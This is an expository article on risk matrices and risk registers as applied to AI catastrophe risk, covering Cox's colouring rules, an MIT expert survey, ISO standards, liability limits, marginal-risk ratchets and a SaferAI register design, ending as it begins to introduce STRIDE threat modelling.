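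For example, two neighbouring cells might both cover probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, with the green cell covering consequences from 0.3 to 0.5 and the red cell covering consequences from 0.5 to 0.7. A risk in the green cell with a probability of 0.59 and a consequence of 0.49 has an expected loss of 0.29. A risk in the red cell with a probability of 0.41 and a consequence of 0.51 has an expected loss of only 0.21, yet the matrix ranks it higher. Moving the edge doesn't help, because risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve (as consequence rises, probability must fall to keep the product the same), while the edges of cells are vertical or horizontal. Wherever a green cell and a red cell share an edge, some risks in the green cell will be larger than some in the red cell.

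For a similar reason, no red cell can appear in the column for the lowest probabilities or the row for the mildest consequences. Every cell there contains risks close to zero.

Betweenness requires that a small rise in probability and consequence never move a risk from green to red without an intermediate yellow step. No 2 by 2 matrix meets this requirement.

Ideally, consistent colouring would give all risks of the same size the same colour. No grid can do that, again because the curves of equal risk cut across the cells, so Cox applies the rule only to red and green. A cell becomes yellow if its risks overlap with those in both red and green cells, so it can contain some risks larger than some red ones and others smaller than some green ones.

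Together, the three rules allow only one colouring of a 3 by 3 matrix and one of a 4 by 4 matrix. This is the 4 by 4 version, with probability across the top:

| Consequence | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | **Green** | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0 to 0.25 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

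Even this matrix conclusively ranks few pairs of risks. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, there is only a 22% chance that, of two picked at random, one is in a green cell and the other in a red cell (2 × 7/16 × 4/16).

A rare catastrophe belongs in the bold cell, which has to be green. This is reasonable on Cox's scale because no consequence can exceed 1, so the expected loss is at most 0.25 in that cell and at least 0.25 in any red cell. The New Zealand advice that the lowest likelihood must be acceptable even for the highest impact amounts to the same rule.

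The reasoning fails when the top row has no upper limit. A cell for probabilities under 0.2% and more than 1,000 deaths, for example, includes both a one-in-a-billion chance of 1,001 deaths and a 0.1% chance of a billion deaths. If the cell is green, it contains risks far larger than some red ones, and if it is red, it contains risks far smaller than some green ones. That leaves yellow, which gives almost no information about the size of a risk, so the matrix is least informative in the cell for rare catastrophes.

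### A matrix that does worse than chance

Cox's best-known example uses a 2 by 2 grid split at 0.5. A risk is low if its probability and consequence are both below 0.5, high if both are above, and medium otherwise. The example assumes that more severe events are less likely, with probability always equal to 0.75 minus consequence.

| Consequence | Probability | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
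| 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

A risk on this line is rated low only if its consequence is between 0.25 and 0.5. The expected loss is 0.125 (0.25 × 0.5) at both ends of that range and higher in between. Outside the range, the rating rises to medium and the expected loss falls below 0.125. No risk is rated high, because probability and consequence never add up to more than 0.75. Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless". A manager who always deals with the medium risk before the low one will be wrong every time, whereas one choosing by coin toss would be right half the time.

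The 4 by 4 matrix above ranks the risks in this example correctly, moving the formerly low risks to a yellow cell and turning all the others green. But it wrongly rates a risk with a consequence of 0.95 and a probability of 0.2 (green, with an expected loss of 0.19) below one with 0.3 for both (yellow, with an expected loss of 0.09). The 2 by 2 grid would have ranked that pair correctly. Without knowing how probability and consequence are related, a designer can't choose a grid that is safe in both cases.

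The frequency and severity of AI harms are probably negatively correlated. Chatbots give wrong answers and help with scams every day, but no AI system has yet caused mass deaths. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) argue in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that we should generally expect this pattern because organisations work hardest to prevent the most serious events, which makes them rarer. The exact relationship for AI is unknown, and there is no reason to expect it to be a straight line like Cox's. If the worst harms are so large that they have the highest expected loss despite being rare, a matrix like the 4 by 4 one would underrate them.

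Vatanpour and colleagues also checked how much negative correlation matters in practice. They plotted 12 infections that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada, using mostly donor data from 1987 to 1996. The frequencies ranged from less than one in a million to nine in ten, and they assigned severities from 10 to 100,000. More severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81.

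The matrix, which had logarithmic scales, ranked the real infections correctly by colour. Every yellow infection had a higher calculated risk than every green one. Range compression was severe, since risks within the green category differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers produced a reversal only by inventing four more hazards that fitted the trend in the data. Two of these were rated medium although their risks, 0.21 and 0.5, were well below the risk of 3 for a real virus rated low.

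They concluded that the problem is real but limited, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. This mildly supports using matrices, but results from one data set are weak evidence about how matrices would perform on another. The blood banks also knew roughly how common each infection was, whereas nobody knows how likely AI catastrophes are.

### Thirty petroleum papers

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked at how engineers design matrices in practice. They searched the petroleum industry's main library of technical papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They dropped those published before 2000 and kept the 68 that demonstrated a matrix and promoted it as best practice. Removing repeated examples left 30.

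All 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's rules, partly because the rules are strict. Every paper used yellow to mean medium risk, whereas Cox uses it mainly to keep green and red apart. More seriously, eight papers used matrices in which a yellow risk could be larger than the red ones. In the researchers' illustration, a 5% chance of losing $250 million is yellow, with an expected loss of $12.5 million. The largest red risk, a 45% chance of losing $25 million, has an expected loss of $11.25 million.

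An open-ended top category groups losses of very different sizes, and every paper with numerical consequences had one. In the researchers' main example, anything above $20 million is "catastrophic". JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in the industry's own magazine, points out that this puts a $20 million loss in the same category as the roughly $50 billion that BP lost after the Macondo blowout.

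Twenty-five of the papers gave worse risks higher scores, and five gave them lower scores. This choice can change the ranking. Thomas and colleagues used both methods to score three things that can go wrong while drilling a well. The losses are midpoints of the ranges, except for the blowout, where the researchers had to assume an upper limit.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
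|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (1st) | 2 × 3 = 6 (2nd) |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (2nd) | 4 × 2 = 8 (3rd) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | **$2.5 million** | 2 × 6 = 12 (3rd) | 5 × 1 = 5 (1st) |

The more common scoring system completely reverses the true order and puts the blowout last. Adding the scores doesn't correct the order, because the bands are uneven and the top one has no limit. The totals would be 9, 8 and 8. If the blowout were as costly as Macondo, its expected loss would be $2.5 billion, but its score would still be 12.

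The researchers also varied the width of the bands, and this changed which risk came first in three of the four versions they tried. Definitions differed between papers too. One took "frequent" to mean more than once a year, and another took it to mean more than once in ten years.

People filling in a matrix also tend to avoid the ends of the scale. Six papers listed enough risks to check this, and 83% of their probability scores were in the middle categories, compared with the 60% expected from an even spread on a five-point scale. Only 52% of the consequence scores were in the middle, so the habit seems to affect probability more. For a very rare harm, avoiding the lowest score would raise the rating, which is at least a cautious error.

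Thomas and colleagues measured distortion with a "lie factor", which divides the percentage increase in the real quantity by the percentage increase in the score. Going from category 3 to category 4 in the drilling matrix raises the midpoint loss by 380%, from $625,000 to $3 million, but raises the score by only 33%, so the lie factor is about 11.4. All nine papers with enough data to calculate the factor had a value above 1 on at least one axis, and the largest was 5,935. But the measure overstates distortion on logarithmic axes, where each step is meant to be much larger than the last. A matrix with tenfold bands numbered 1 to 5 would have a factor of at least 9, even if its users added the scores correctly.

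The study covers one industry and counts faults in published designs, without following any company to see whether a badly coloured cell led to a bad decision. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when Bratvold presented the work, some practitioners replied that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws, and Bratvold answered that using them meant "having the wrong conversation".

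### What a single rating leaves out

Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices, many of which repeat Cox's. One problem, which Cox's abstract doesn't cover, is that category numbers show only order, like finishing positions in a race. Multiplying "high" by "moderate" is meaningless, but replacing the words with 3 and 2 makes it look like valid arithmetic. Logarithmic bands largely avoid this problem because their numbers represent real ratios.

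A rating also hides how unsure the assessor was, and this problem is harder to fix. Suppose an expert thinks there is an even chance that the probability of a certain AI catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 and an even chance that it is 4%. The average is about 2%, which falls in the third of the British register's five likelihood columns. A colleague with the same beliefs who rates only the lower probability would choose the first column. A reader could not tell from either rating that the assessor gave equal weight to two very different probabilities.

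People tend to treat probabilities below about 5% as if they were zero, according to research that Wall cites, which makes the lower end of the scale even less reliable. The first three columns of the British scale are in that range, and most people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely would put it in one of them.

Krisper also objects to scores that fall when a hazard becomes easier to detect, questioning whether easier detection makes the hazard less severe. NVIDIA's score includes such a factor. It has some justification, because early detection can reduce harm if somebody has time to act, but it doesn't measure how bad an undetected failure would be.

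A scale's top level can also become too low. Krisper gives the example of the European energy label, which graded appliances from A to G. As appliances improved, regulators had to add A+, A++ and A+++, and eventually introduced a new A to G scale. A company that sets its top severity level by the harm current models could cause may likewise need to add levels for future models.

### The MIT survey

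*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to rank AI risks by expert opinion, and was run mainly from MIT and the University of Queensland. The researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the group's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. They rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

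For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no further AI safeguards, and once assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective steps.

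Without further safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic steps, five were still above 10%, and all 24 were at 5% or more. These five had the highest average severity without further safeguards:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
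| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The average comes from numbering the levels 1 to 5 and weighting each by its probability. MIT FutureTech's interactive chart *Severity × Likelihood* plots this average against the chance of at least substantial harm and says that risks towards the upper right need immediate attention.

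This average can rank a possible catastrophe far too low. A 1% chance of catastrophe with a 99% chance of negligible harm scores:

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04

A risk certain to cause minor harm scores 2. If all the remaining probability is on negligible harm, a catastrophe needs a 25% chance to match certain minor harm and a 50% chance to match certain substantial harm. In the survey, substantial physical harm meant 1 to 99 casualties, so under the average, a 50% chance of a million deaths would rank no worse than an accident certain to cause a handful of injuries. If each level scored ten times the one below, starting from 1, the rare catastrophe would score about 101 and the certain minor harm 10.

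None of the survey's actual risks looked like this, because the experts put a lot of probability on both moderate and extreme outcomes. But the five risks in the table still differ in their chance of catastrophe, from 12.8% to 21.5%, even though their averages are within 0.05 points of one another. Several of the intervals overlap, so the order by chance of catastrophe is uncertain too.

The average also misled at least one newsroom. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* lists the five risks in the table. It leaves out AI misalignment (systems pursuing aims that conflict with human ones), which isn't in the top five by average severity but belongs on a list of the likeliest catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues report that pragmatic steps would cut the chance of catastrophe from misalignment by 8 percentage points, to 9%, so the chance without those steps must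 be about 17%, well above the figure for false information.

Saeri and colleagues asked for full distributions because a single category would have concealed the experts' uncertainty, and they published the distributions and the underlying data. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey's website, charts the chance of catastrophe for each risk separately, so anyone who cares mainly about extreme harm can rank the risks by that chance instead of by the average.

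Even that number combines very different events. The top level has no upper limit, so the death of a million people and the death of everyone count equally. A $100 billion loss also counts the same as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. The researchers acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The scale also has a gap: severe financial losses stop at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no category.

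The survey also didn't ask which safeguards would work or what they would cost, information Cox considered necessary for spending decisions. The ranking therefore shows what worries the experts, not where money would do the most good. These experts may also be more worried than most, since many volunteered.

### What better design can repair

Better design would prevent many of the errors in these examples. In the car and plane example, suppose each band on both axes covers a factor of ten and the company adds the scores. The car, with 52 small leaks a year, scores 2 for frequency and 1 for impact. The plane, with two large leaks, scores at least 1 and 3, so it now correctly ranks first. Part of the improvement comes from splitting Krisper's open-ended category for everything above ten litres. Companies can also define their words in numbers, check the colours against Cox's rules and ask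 assessors to record a range instead of a single cell.

Adding severity rows helps with the open-ended top row, but the likelihood axis has no lower limit. Suppose one AI harm has a 0.5% chance of killing 10,000 people and another has a 0.1% chance of killing a billion. The expected deaths are 50 and 1 million. On the British matrix, both are in the top row and the second is one column lower for likelihood, so it looks like the smaller risk. Extra rows would put the two in the right order. But the ranking depends almost entirely on whether the second probability is 0.1% or one in a billion, and extra rows wouldn't help anyone decide that.

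However carefully a company draws a risk matrix, some cells will group risks of different sizes. The matrix also doesn't show when two risks have a common cause, or when one safeguard, such as protecting a model's files from theft, would reduce several risks at once. The company must decide separately how much worse a million deaths in one event are than a million deaths spread over a century. Listing an estimated range for each risk avoids grouping them in cells, but it still requires extra analysis of common causes and the same value judgement about deaths.

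It is unclear how much these faults matter in practice, because hardly anyone has compared decisions made with and without matrices. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve risk management. Thomas and colleagues searched for such evidence and found none, but allowed that any method that gets people discussing risks may be better than nothing. Krisper warns that the discussion can give people a sense of achievement whether or not it produces anything useful.

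Feedback is slow for any method, including a quantitative one, because years may pass between an assessment and the event it concerns. By then the assessors may have left the company. Researchers could get quicker answers by using hazards of known size, such as the Canadian blood infections. They could give one group a matrix and another the figures, give both the same safety budget, and compare how much harm each group prevented. Neither group could be scored this way on an AI catastrophe, because its frequency is unknown.

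## Whether a company's register can represent harm to everyone else

A company's risk register could leave out most of a catastrophe even if its matrix were drawn perfectly, because the ratings depend on whose losses the company counts. ISO describes the purpose of risk management as creating and protecting value, and judges consequences by the organisation's own objectives. Under Guide 51, the safety guide that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the measure is harm to people.

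Suppose criminals use a company's AI model to shut down a hospital network, and 200 patients die. A register built on ISO 31000 might record the consequence as $300 million in lawsuits and lost customers, while one built on Guide 51 would record 200 deaths. If the families can't prove that the model was involved, the dollar figure could fall to almost nothing, but the number of deaths would stay the same.

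A company that follows ISO 31000 can make "no deaths among the public" one of its objectives, and its register would then look much like one built on Guide 51. But the company decides whether to include that objective, which would compete with others, such as revenue.

Safety engineers and ISO's risk specialists disagreed about this before the first edition of ISO 31000 appeared in 2009. According to Marsden's lecture slides, *The ISO 31000 standard on risk management*, IEC's safety committee withdrew its support, arguing that a general-purpose process should exclude safety risks and that any risk to people is unacceptable. The ISO group replied that most human activities create some safety risk and that a uniform process is useful. This is a convincing answer to the claim that any risk is unacceptable, since nobody could run a railway or a hospital at zero risk. It is a less convincing argument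 for including safety in a general-purpose process. In a note to the guide on risk assessment techniques that accompanied ISO 31000, IEC (2009) said the guide didn't deal specifically with safety and referred standards writers to Guide 51.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects*, is written for people who draft standards, so a company has to turn it into its own procedures. The third edition (2014) put more emphasis on reducing risk and added provisions for vulnerable consumers. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the guide ranks safety measures by how reliable they are likely to be. Safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for users, because guards can fail and people ignore warnings. For an AI model, the equivalents might be removing weapons research from the training data, filtering the model's answers, and forbidding misuse in the terms of service.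 Removing material from the training data may leave a model robustly ignorant of complex scientific subjects, but it seems to work less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. In NIST's example register, all three measures would have the same response type, "mitigate".

### A company that can't pay for the harm

Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and each year there is a 1% chance that its AI model causes $5 trillion of harm. These numbers are invented. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is:

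probability × the smaller of the harm and the company's worth

| | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the event happens | $5 trillion | $500 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Yearly saving from halving the probability | $25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Yearly saving from halving the harm | $25 billion | **$0** |

The other $45 billion of expected loss falls on everyone else. A safeguard that costs $10 billion a year and halves the probability is worth the money for society, but it costs the company four times what the company saves. In the last row, halving the harm to $2.5 trillion would save the company nothing, because it would be bankrupt either way. A purely financial register therefore gives a company no reason to pay for emergency shutdowns, early warnings or anything else that makes a catastrophe smaller, unless it brings the harm below $500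 billion.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed "judgment-proof" injurers, who can't pay for all the harm they cause. He showed that if courts hold them liable regardless of fault, they tend to take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance.

A negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it was careless, can work better. Suppose the safeguard costs $4 billion instead of $10 billion, and a court would consider a company without it negligent. If the company is liable regardless of fault, the safeguard saves it $2.5 billion, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. Under the negligence rule, a company with the safeguard owes nothing, so it saves the full $5 billion and buys it. It would still refuse at $10 billion. The rule also requires courts to know what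 adequate care is, which is far from settled for frontier AI.

The calculation covers only the company's financial incentives. It leaves out the benefits to customers, which could justify accepting some risk. Executives may also care a great deal about strangers' lives, and some may fear prison more than bankruptcy. But concern for outsiders will affect the ratings only if somebody writes it into the criteria.

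Risk-bearing capacity, a common criterion, makes the problem worse. It is the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. If the company in the example decides that it can survive a loss of $50 billion, a tenth of its worth, and its share price then doubles, it might raise the limit to $100 billion, although the public can't bear any more harm than before. A disaster that costs outsiders $400 billion but leads to only $20 billion in successful claims would be within either limit.

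Risk transfer has a similar flaw, because a contract that makes customers responsible for misuse lowers the company's residual risk without preventing any misuse. Liability insurance is more useful, because it can pay victims when the company can't, and an insurer may require safeguards before it sells a policy. But an insurer would need $5 trillion to cover the whole loss in the example.

NIST's fictional organisation accepts the risk that its old reception PC will be stolen, which is reasonable because it owns the PC. When an AI company marks a risk to the public "accepted", it accepts that risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. A register could at least have separate columns for the company's losses and the harm to outsiders, with a rule that managers can accept only the risk of company losses on their own authority.

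### What one line per risk leaves out

Even if a register counts harm to outsiders, listing each risk on its own line can hide the causes they share. Suppose a company lists three risks from its model, a ransomware wave, a biological attack and a collapse of trust in an election, each with a 1% chance per year. If they are independent, the chance of all three in the same year is one in a million. But if each would happen if, and only if, thieves copied the model's files, and the chance of such a theft is also 1%, then the chance of all three is 1%, or 10,000 times as high. The three lines in the register would look the same in both cases. Shared safeguards create a similar problem, because if one filter is the main control on five lines, its failure makes all five wrong at once.

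Adding up the ratings doesn't give the total risk either. Suppose a register has 20 independent risks, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe over five years. Each belongs in the second of the British register's five likelihood columns, so a board that read the register line by line would see nothing above "unlikely". But the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5% (1 − 0.995²⁰), which belongs in the fourth column.

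Ziosi and colleagues describe several ways to combine risks, from weighted sums to methods that account for how one risk affects another. Established practice also allows an organisation to accept a risk because it has reduced another by at least as much. This makes sense when both risks fall on the same factory workers, but less sense when a company accepts the risk of helping bioweapon makers because it has improved protection from fraud, since the people who benefit are not the people who might die. In their frameworks, AI developers mostly judge risks one at a time. The frameworks leave unclear how to judge the total, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

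A risk that nobody has identified has no line in the register. One of Marsden's slides defines the risk of an industrial installation as the set of all the lines in a table of scenarios, probabilities and consequences, so a scenario that nobody thought of counts as zero. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, give an AI example. Assessors might consider only the biology a model learned in training. Once models can read very long documents, a user can supply the missing knowledge, so the original analysis no longer covers the danger. Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a fixed list of categories. Published lists of AI risks also help, but Ziosi and colleagues pass on a warning that such lists can look more complete than they are.

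Registers also go out of date. If a company reviews its register every January and gives its model powerful new tools in February, the ratings could be wrong for 11 months. This is a fault in how companies use registers more than in the standard, because ISO tells organisations to anticipate changes and respond to them promptly. But the standard also changes slowly. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023 and is still drafting its replacement.

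Finally, a figure for residual risk is only as good as the assumptions about the controls. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a certain harm, and a filter is supposed to remove 95% of that risk. The register would give a residual risk of 0.5%. If there is a one-in-five chance that the filter doesn't work at all, the true figure is:

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%

That is nearly five times as high. ISO 31000 notes that controls may not have the effect people assume. For older technologies, practitioners can often estimate from experience how far the actual effect differs from the assumed one. Many AI safeguards are too new for that, so the 95% in a real register may be little more than a guess.

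### Critics of ISO 31000 and enterprise risk management

Risk researchers have criticised ISO 31000 since it appeared. In a 2010 article in *Risk Analysis*, Matthew Leitch called the standard unclear and impossible to comply with, and argued that following it would lead to illogical decisions. He also complained that it contained little about probability, data or models. A company could follow every step of the standard without estimating how likely its AI system is to kill anyone.

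In the same issue, one of the standard's main authors defended it. Purdy (2010) wrote in *ISO 31000:2009* that the standard was meant to begin resolving the inconsistencies between many different approaches, and that compromise is an inevitable part of standardisation. This is a fair defence of a shared vocabulary, but a weaker defence of using the standard to decide whether a dangerous product is safe enough.

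John Adams, a British writer on risk, made a more basic complaint in *ISO 31000*, that he had finished reading the standard, like other risk management guidance, with no idea what the risk manager is supposed to do. Purdy answered Adams too, and conceded that standards may not reflect the best available practice or leading thinking. In *Is ISO 31000 fit for purpose?*, Adams dismissed this answer as mostly explaining and excusing the standard's imperfections. Purdy's concession matters for AI companies in Europe because the EU's Code of Practice requires state-of-the-art methods for estimating risk, so a company can't assume that following ISO 31000 is enough.

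Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, criticized the standard's concept of risk in *The flaws of the ISO 31000 conceptualisation of risk* (2017). *The strong power of standards in the safety and risk fields* (Aven and Ylönen, 2019) examines the standard's scientific basis, its consistency and the way committees develop it. It concludes that the growing reliance on such standards seriously threatens progress in the field, and calls for broader and more scientific forums to guide practice. In AI, where methods are changing quickly, a committee could easily fix a poor one in place for years. But companies need some common language before anyone can compare their registers, and scientific forums can also take a long time to agree.

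Lalonde and Boiral (2012) take a milder position in *Managing risks through ISO 31000*. They see value in the standard but warn that misconceptions about it lead to pitfalls. The argument continues. New Zealand Security Magazine (2023), in *ISO 31000:2018 must be reformed!*, reports on a white paper that traces the standard to models from the 1980s, and Ingvarson (2025) describes the use of risk management standards in regulation as debated in *Who influences standardisation processes?*.

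Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, criticised enterprise risk management more generally in *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009), written after the financial crisis. He objected to the idea that an organisation has a single risk appetite, and to systems that mainly produce an audit trail. He also argued that enterprise risk management can't represent how organisations depend on one another. A bank's own risk reports could look sound while dozens of other banks held the same bad assets. Likewise, five AI companies could each have a well-kept register while all relying on the same flawed safety test.

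Defenders of ISO 31000 have an answer to the point about documents. According to Marsden, the standard treats risk management as part of strategic decisions, whereas COSO, an American framework for enterprise risk management, treats it mainly as compliance. They have a weaker answer on interdependence, because ISO wrote the standard for the risks that an organisation faces, and nobody keeps a register for the AI industry as a whole.

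### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Many AI companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI uses the concept explicitly and that Microsoft's framework implies it. OpenAI and Meta also limit their frameworks to "net new" risks.

Marginal risk is the right measure for some decisions. If criminals can already get the same help from a free model, withholding a new one protects nobody. The measure works poorly when the baseline includes the industry's own recent releases. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and two companies take turns releasing models. Each accepts an increase in risk of up to 10% over the models already available.

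| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Increase the company reports | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, first model | 1.00% | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| Company B, first model | 1.10% | 1.21% | 10% | 21% |
| Company A, second model | 1.21% | 1.33% | 10% | 33% |
| Company B, second model | 1.33% | 1.46% | 10% | 46% |

After eight releases the risk has more than doubled, to 2.14%, and neither company has broken its rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

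Marginal risk can even be zero for every company while the total is large. In the invented terrorism example, attacks kill 20 people a year without AI and 60 with it. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and either model alone would be enough to raise the toll to 60. Each company can truthfully report that removing its model would save nobody, because the terrorists would use the other company's. Together the models add 40 deaths a year, and neither company's register has an entry for them.

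European transport regulation also compares new systems with old ones. Under its GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. A new train usually replaces an old one, so total risk stays about the same, but a new AI model is often used alongside older ones, and if a company has published a model's files, nobody can recall the copies.

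A company could avoid the ratchet by reporting two numbers, the increase over today's models and the increase over a fixed date, such as the end of 2022. The second number would get harder to estimate every year, as the world without advanced AI became more hypothetical, but it would still show the 46% in the table. To account for the 40 deaths, somebody would also have to assess the companies together, which is a job for a regulator or an industry body.

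### A register with indicators for risks and controls

Campos and colleagues at SaferAI propose a different kind of register as part of the framework behind the organization's company scores. For each risk, they would pair the key risk indicators with key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. The table lists their proposed fields, with invented entries for a model that could help criminals attack companies.

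| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Risk owner | Head of product |
| Risk level | Chance per year of more than $500 million in damage: 4% before safeguards, 0.8% after |
| Key risk indicators | Score on Cybench hacking puzzles: 57%. Confirmed criminal uses last month: 6 |
| Mitigation status and key control indicators | Security level 3 in place. Successful attempts to bypass the filter last month: 3 |
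| Mapping between the two | At a Cybench score of 60%, the filter must block 90% of attacks to keep the risk below 1% |
| Action plan | Outside test of the filter by June, budget $2 million |

The biggest change from the lost laptop entry is the mapping, which specifies in advance what staff must do when the risk indicator reaches a certain level. Campos and colleagues give their own fictional mapping, in which a model that scores 60% on Cybench requires security level 3 on the RAND scale to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. That control protects against theft of the model but not against a paying customer who gets the model to write malware, so a real entry would need a control indicator for each path to harm.

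Fixing any two of the risk tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator determines the third. If the tolerance is 1% and a model's risk before safeguards is 4%, the safeguards have to remove 75% of that risk. They have to remove 90% if the risk is 10%, and 98% if it is 50%. If the best available safeguards remove 90%, the company has to limit the model's capabilities to keep the risk before safeguards from going above 10%. Campos and colleagues think this is the usual situation, because few safeguards exist for the most serious risks. They would have a company pause development if it can't meet the required control level.

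This design deals with several faults of an ordinary register. Staff monitor the indicators continuously during training and after release, so the ratings don't have to wait for an annual review. They also measure whether safeguards work instead of assuming it. Some indicators cover the outside world, such as how much criminals use AI. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept, and think regulators should ideally set it, so the register includes harm to outsiders from the start.

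They treat the tolerance as a budget that a company can divide among capabilities. A company with a budget of 1% might allow 0.6% for cyberattacks and 0.4% for biological weapons. This solves part of the aggregation problem if someone can estimate both probabilities and the two harms are comparable. But the register records the risk level only for the company's riskiest model, so it wouldn't show whether several models, each within the limit, exceeded it together. It also has no field for shared causes, though both gaps would be easy to fill.

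Most of this work can happen before the final training run. Campos and colleagues recommend that timing partly because strong security takes a long time to build and partly because a company close to a release date is under commercial pressure to compromise. They would assign each risk an owner who is a senior manager other than the chief risk officer.

They acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand in enough detail how AI harms would unfold, and that current methods can't rigorously show that a given level of control keeps the risk within the tolerance. Nobody can yet justify a number like the 90% in the invented mapping. A register full of such numbers could mislead a board more than one that rated the risk "high", although an auditor could at least ask where the numbers came from.

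### What ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 add

ISO/IEC 42001, one of two AI standards that ISO and IEC published in 2023, covers an organisation's overall system for managing its AI work. It requires a company to determine its role, such as developer, provider or customer, and lists possible objectives such as accountability, transparency and enough expertise in AI. Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but not to ISO 31000. A certificate shows that a company has a system for managing AI, but it doesn't establish that a particular model is safe.

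ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000 to AI, which makes it more useful for a risk register. It lists sources of risk that a general standard wouldn't, such as a lack of transparency or technology that isn't ready for its intended use. It also has organisations consider affected communities and society at large, assess impacts on them, and decide how to account for combinations and sequences of risks. A company that took this guidance seriously would have a much better register than NIST's example.

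Both standards date from before general-purpose models became the main concern, and they omit several things that matter for frontier AI. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues found that ISO/IEC 23894 doesn't explicitly cover reporting serious incidents, although some companies' frameworks do. Risk management standards also rarely call for outside testing, or for a quick check of warning signs that triggers a fuller assessment. The companies' frameworks include such checks but seldom explain how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The researchers recommend that future standards combine the two approaches.

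Neither AI standard changes the definition of risk in ISO 31000, but the revision now under way could. ISO has a working group on the revision and a separate ad hoc group on societal risk management. If the third edition included guidance for organisations to record harm to outsiders whether or not it affected their objectives, it would close much of the gap with Guide 51. But ISO 31000 is a guideline, so it still couldn't make a company spend $10 billion to save $2.5 billion.

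## How STRIDE applies to AI systems under attack

To work out how a risk in the register, such as "attacker hijacks our coding assistant", could happen, many security teams start with STRIDE, a checklist of six types of threat. Its inventors had products like Windows and Office in mind. It still works well for the servers, files and passwords around an AI model, but less well for the model itself.

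### Six letters and the properties they protect

*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) set out the six STRIDE categories for Microsoft's own developers. In *20 Years of STRIDE*, Adam Shostack calls the paper revolutionary, although it appeared in an internal journal and outsiders couldn't read it for more than a decade. The 1999 paper distinguishes a threat (anything that could harm the system) from a vulnerability (a weakness that makes the harm possible) and an attack (an action that exploits the weakness). STRIDE lists threats, so a team can use it before the product is built.

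Each threat in STRIDE violates a property the system should have. Spoofing, for example, violates authentication, the check that people and programs are who they claim to be. Shostack (2007) explains in *STRIDE chart* that Microsoft used to ask developers to brainstorm threats, but found that some structure worked a lot better.

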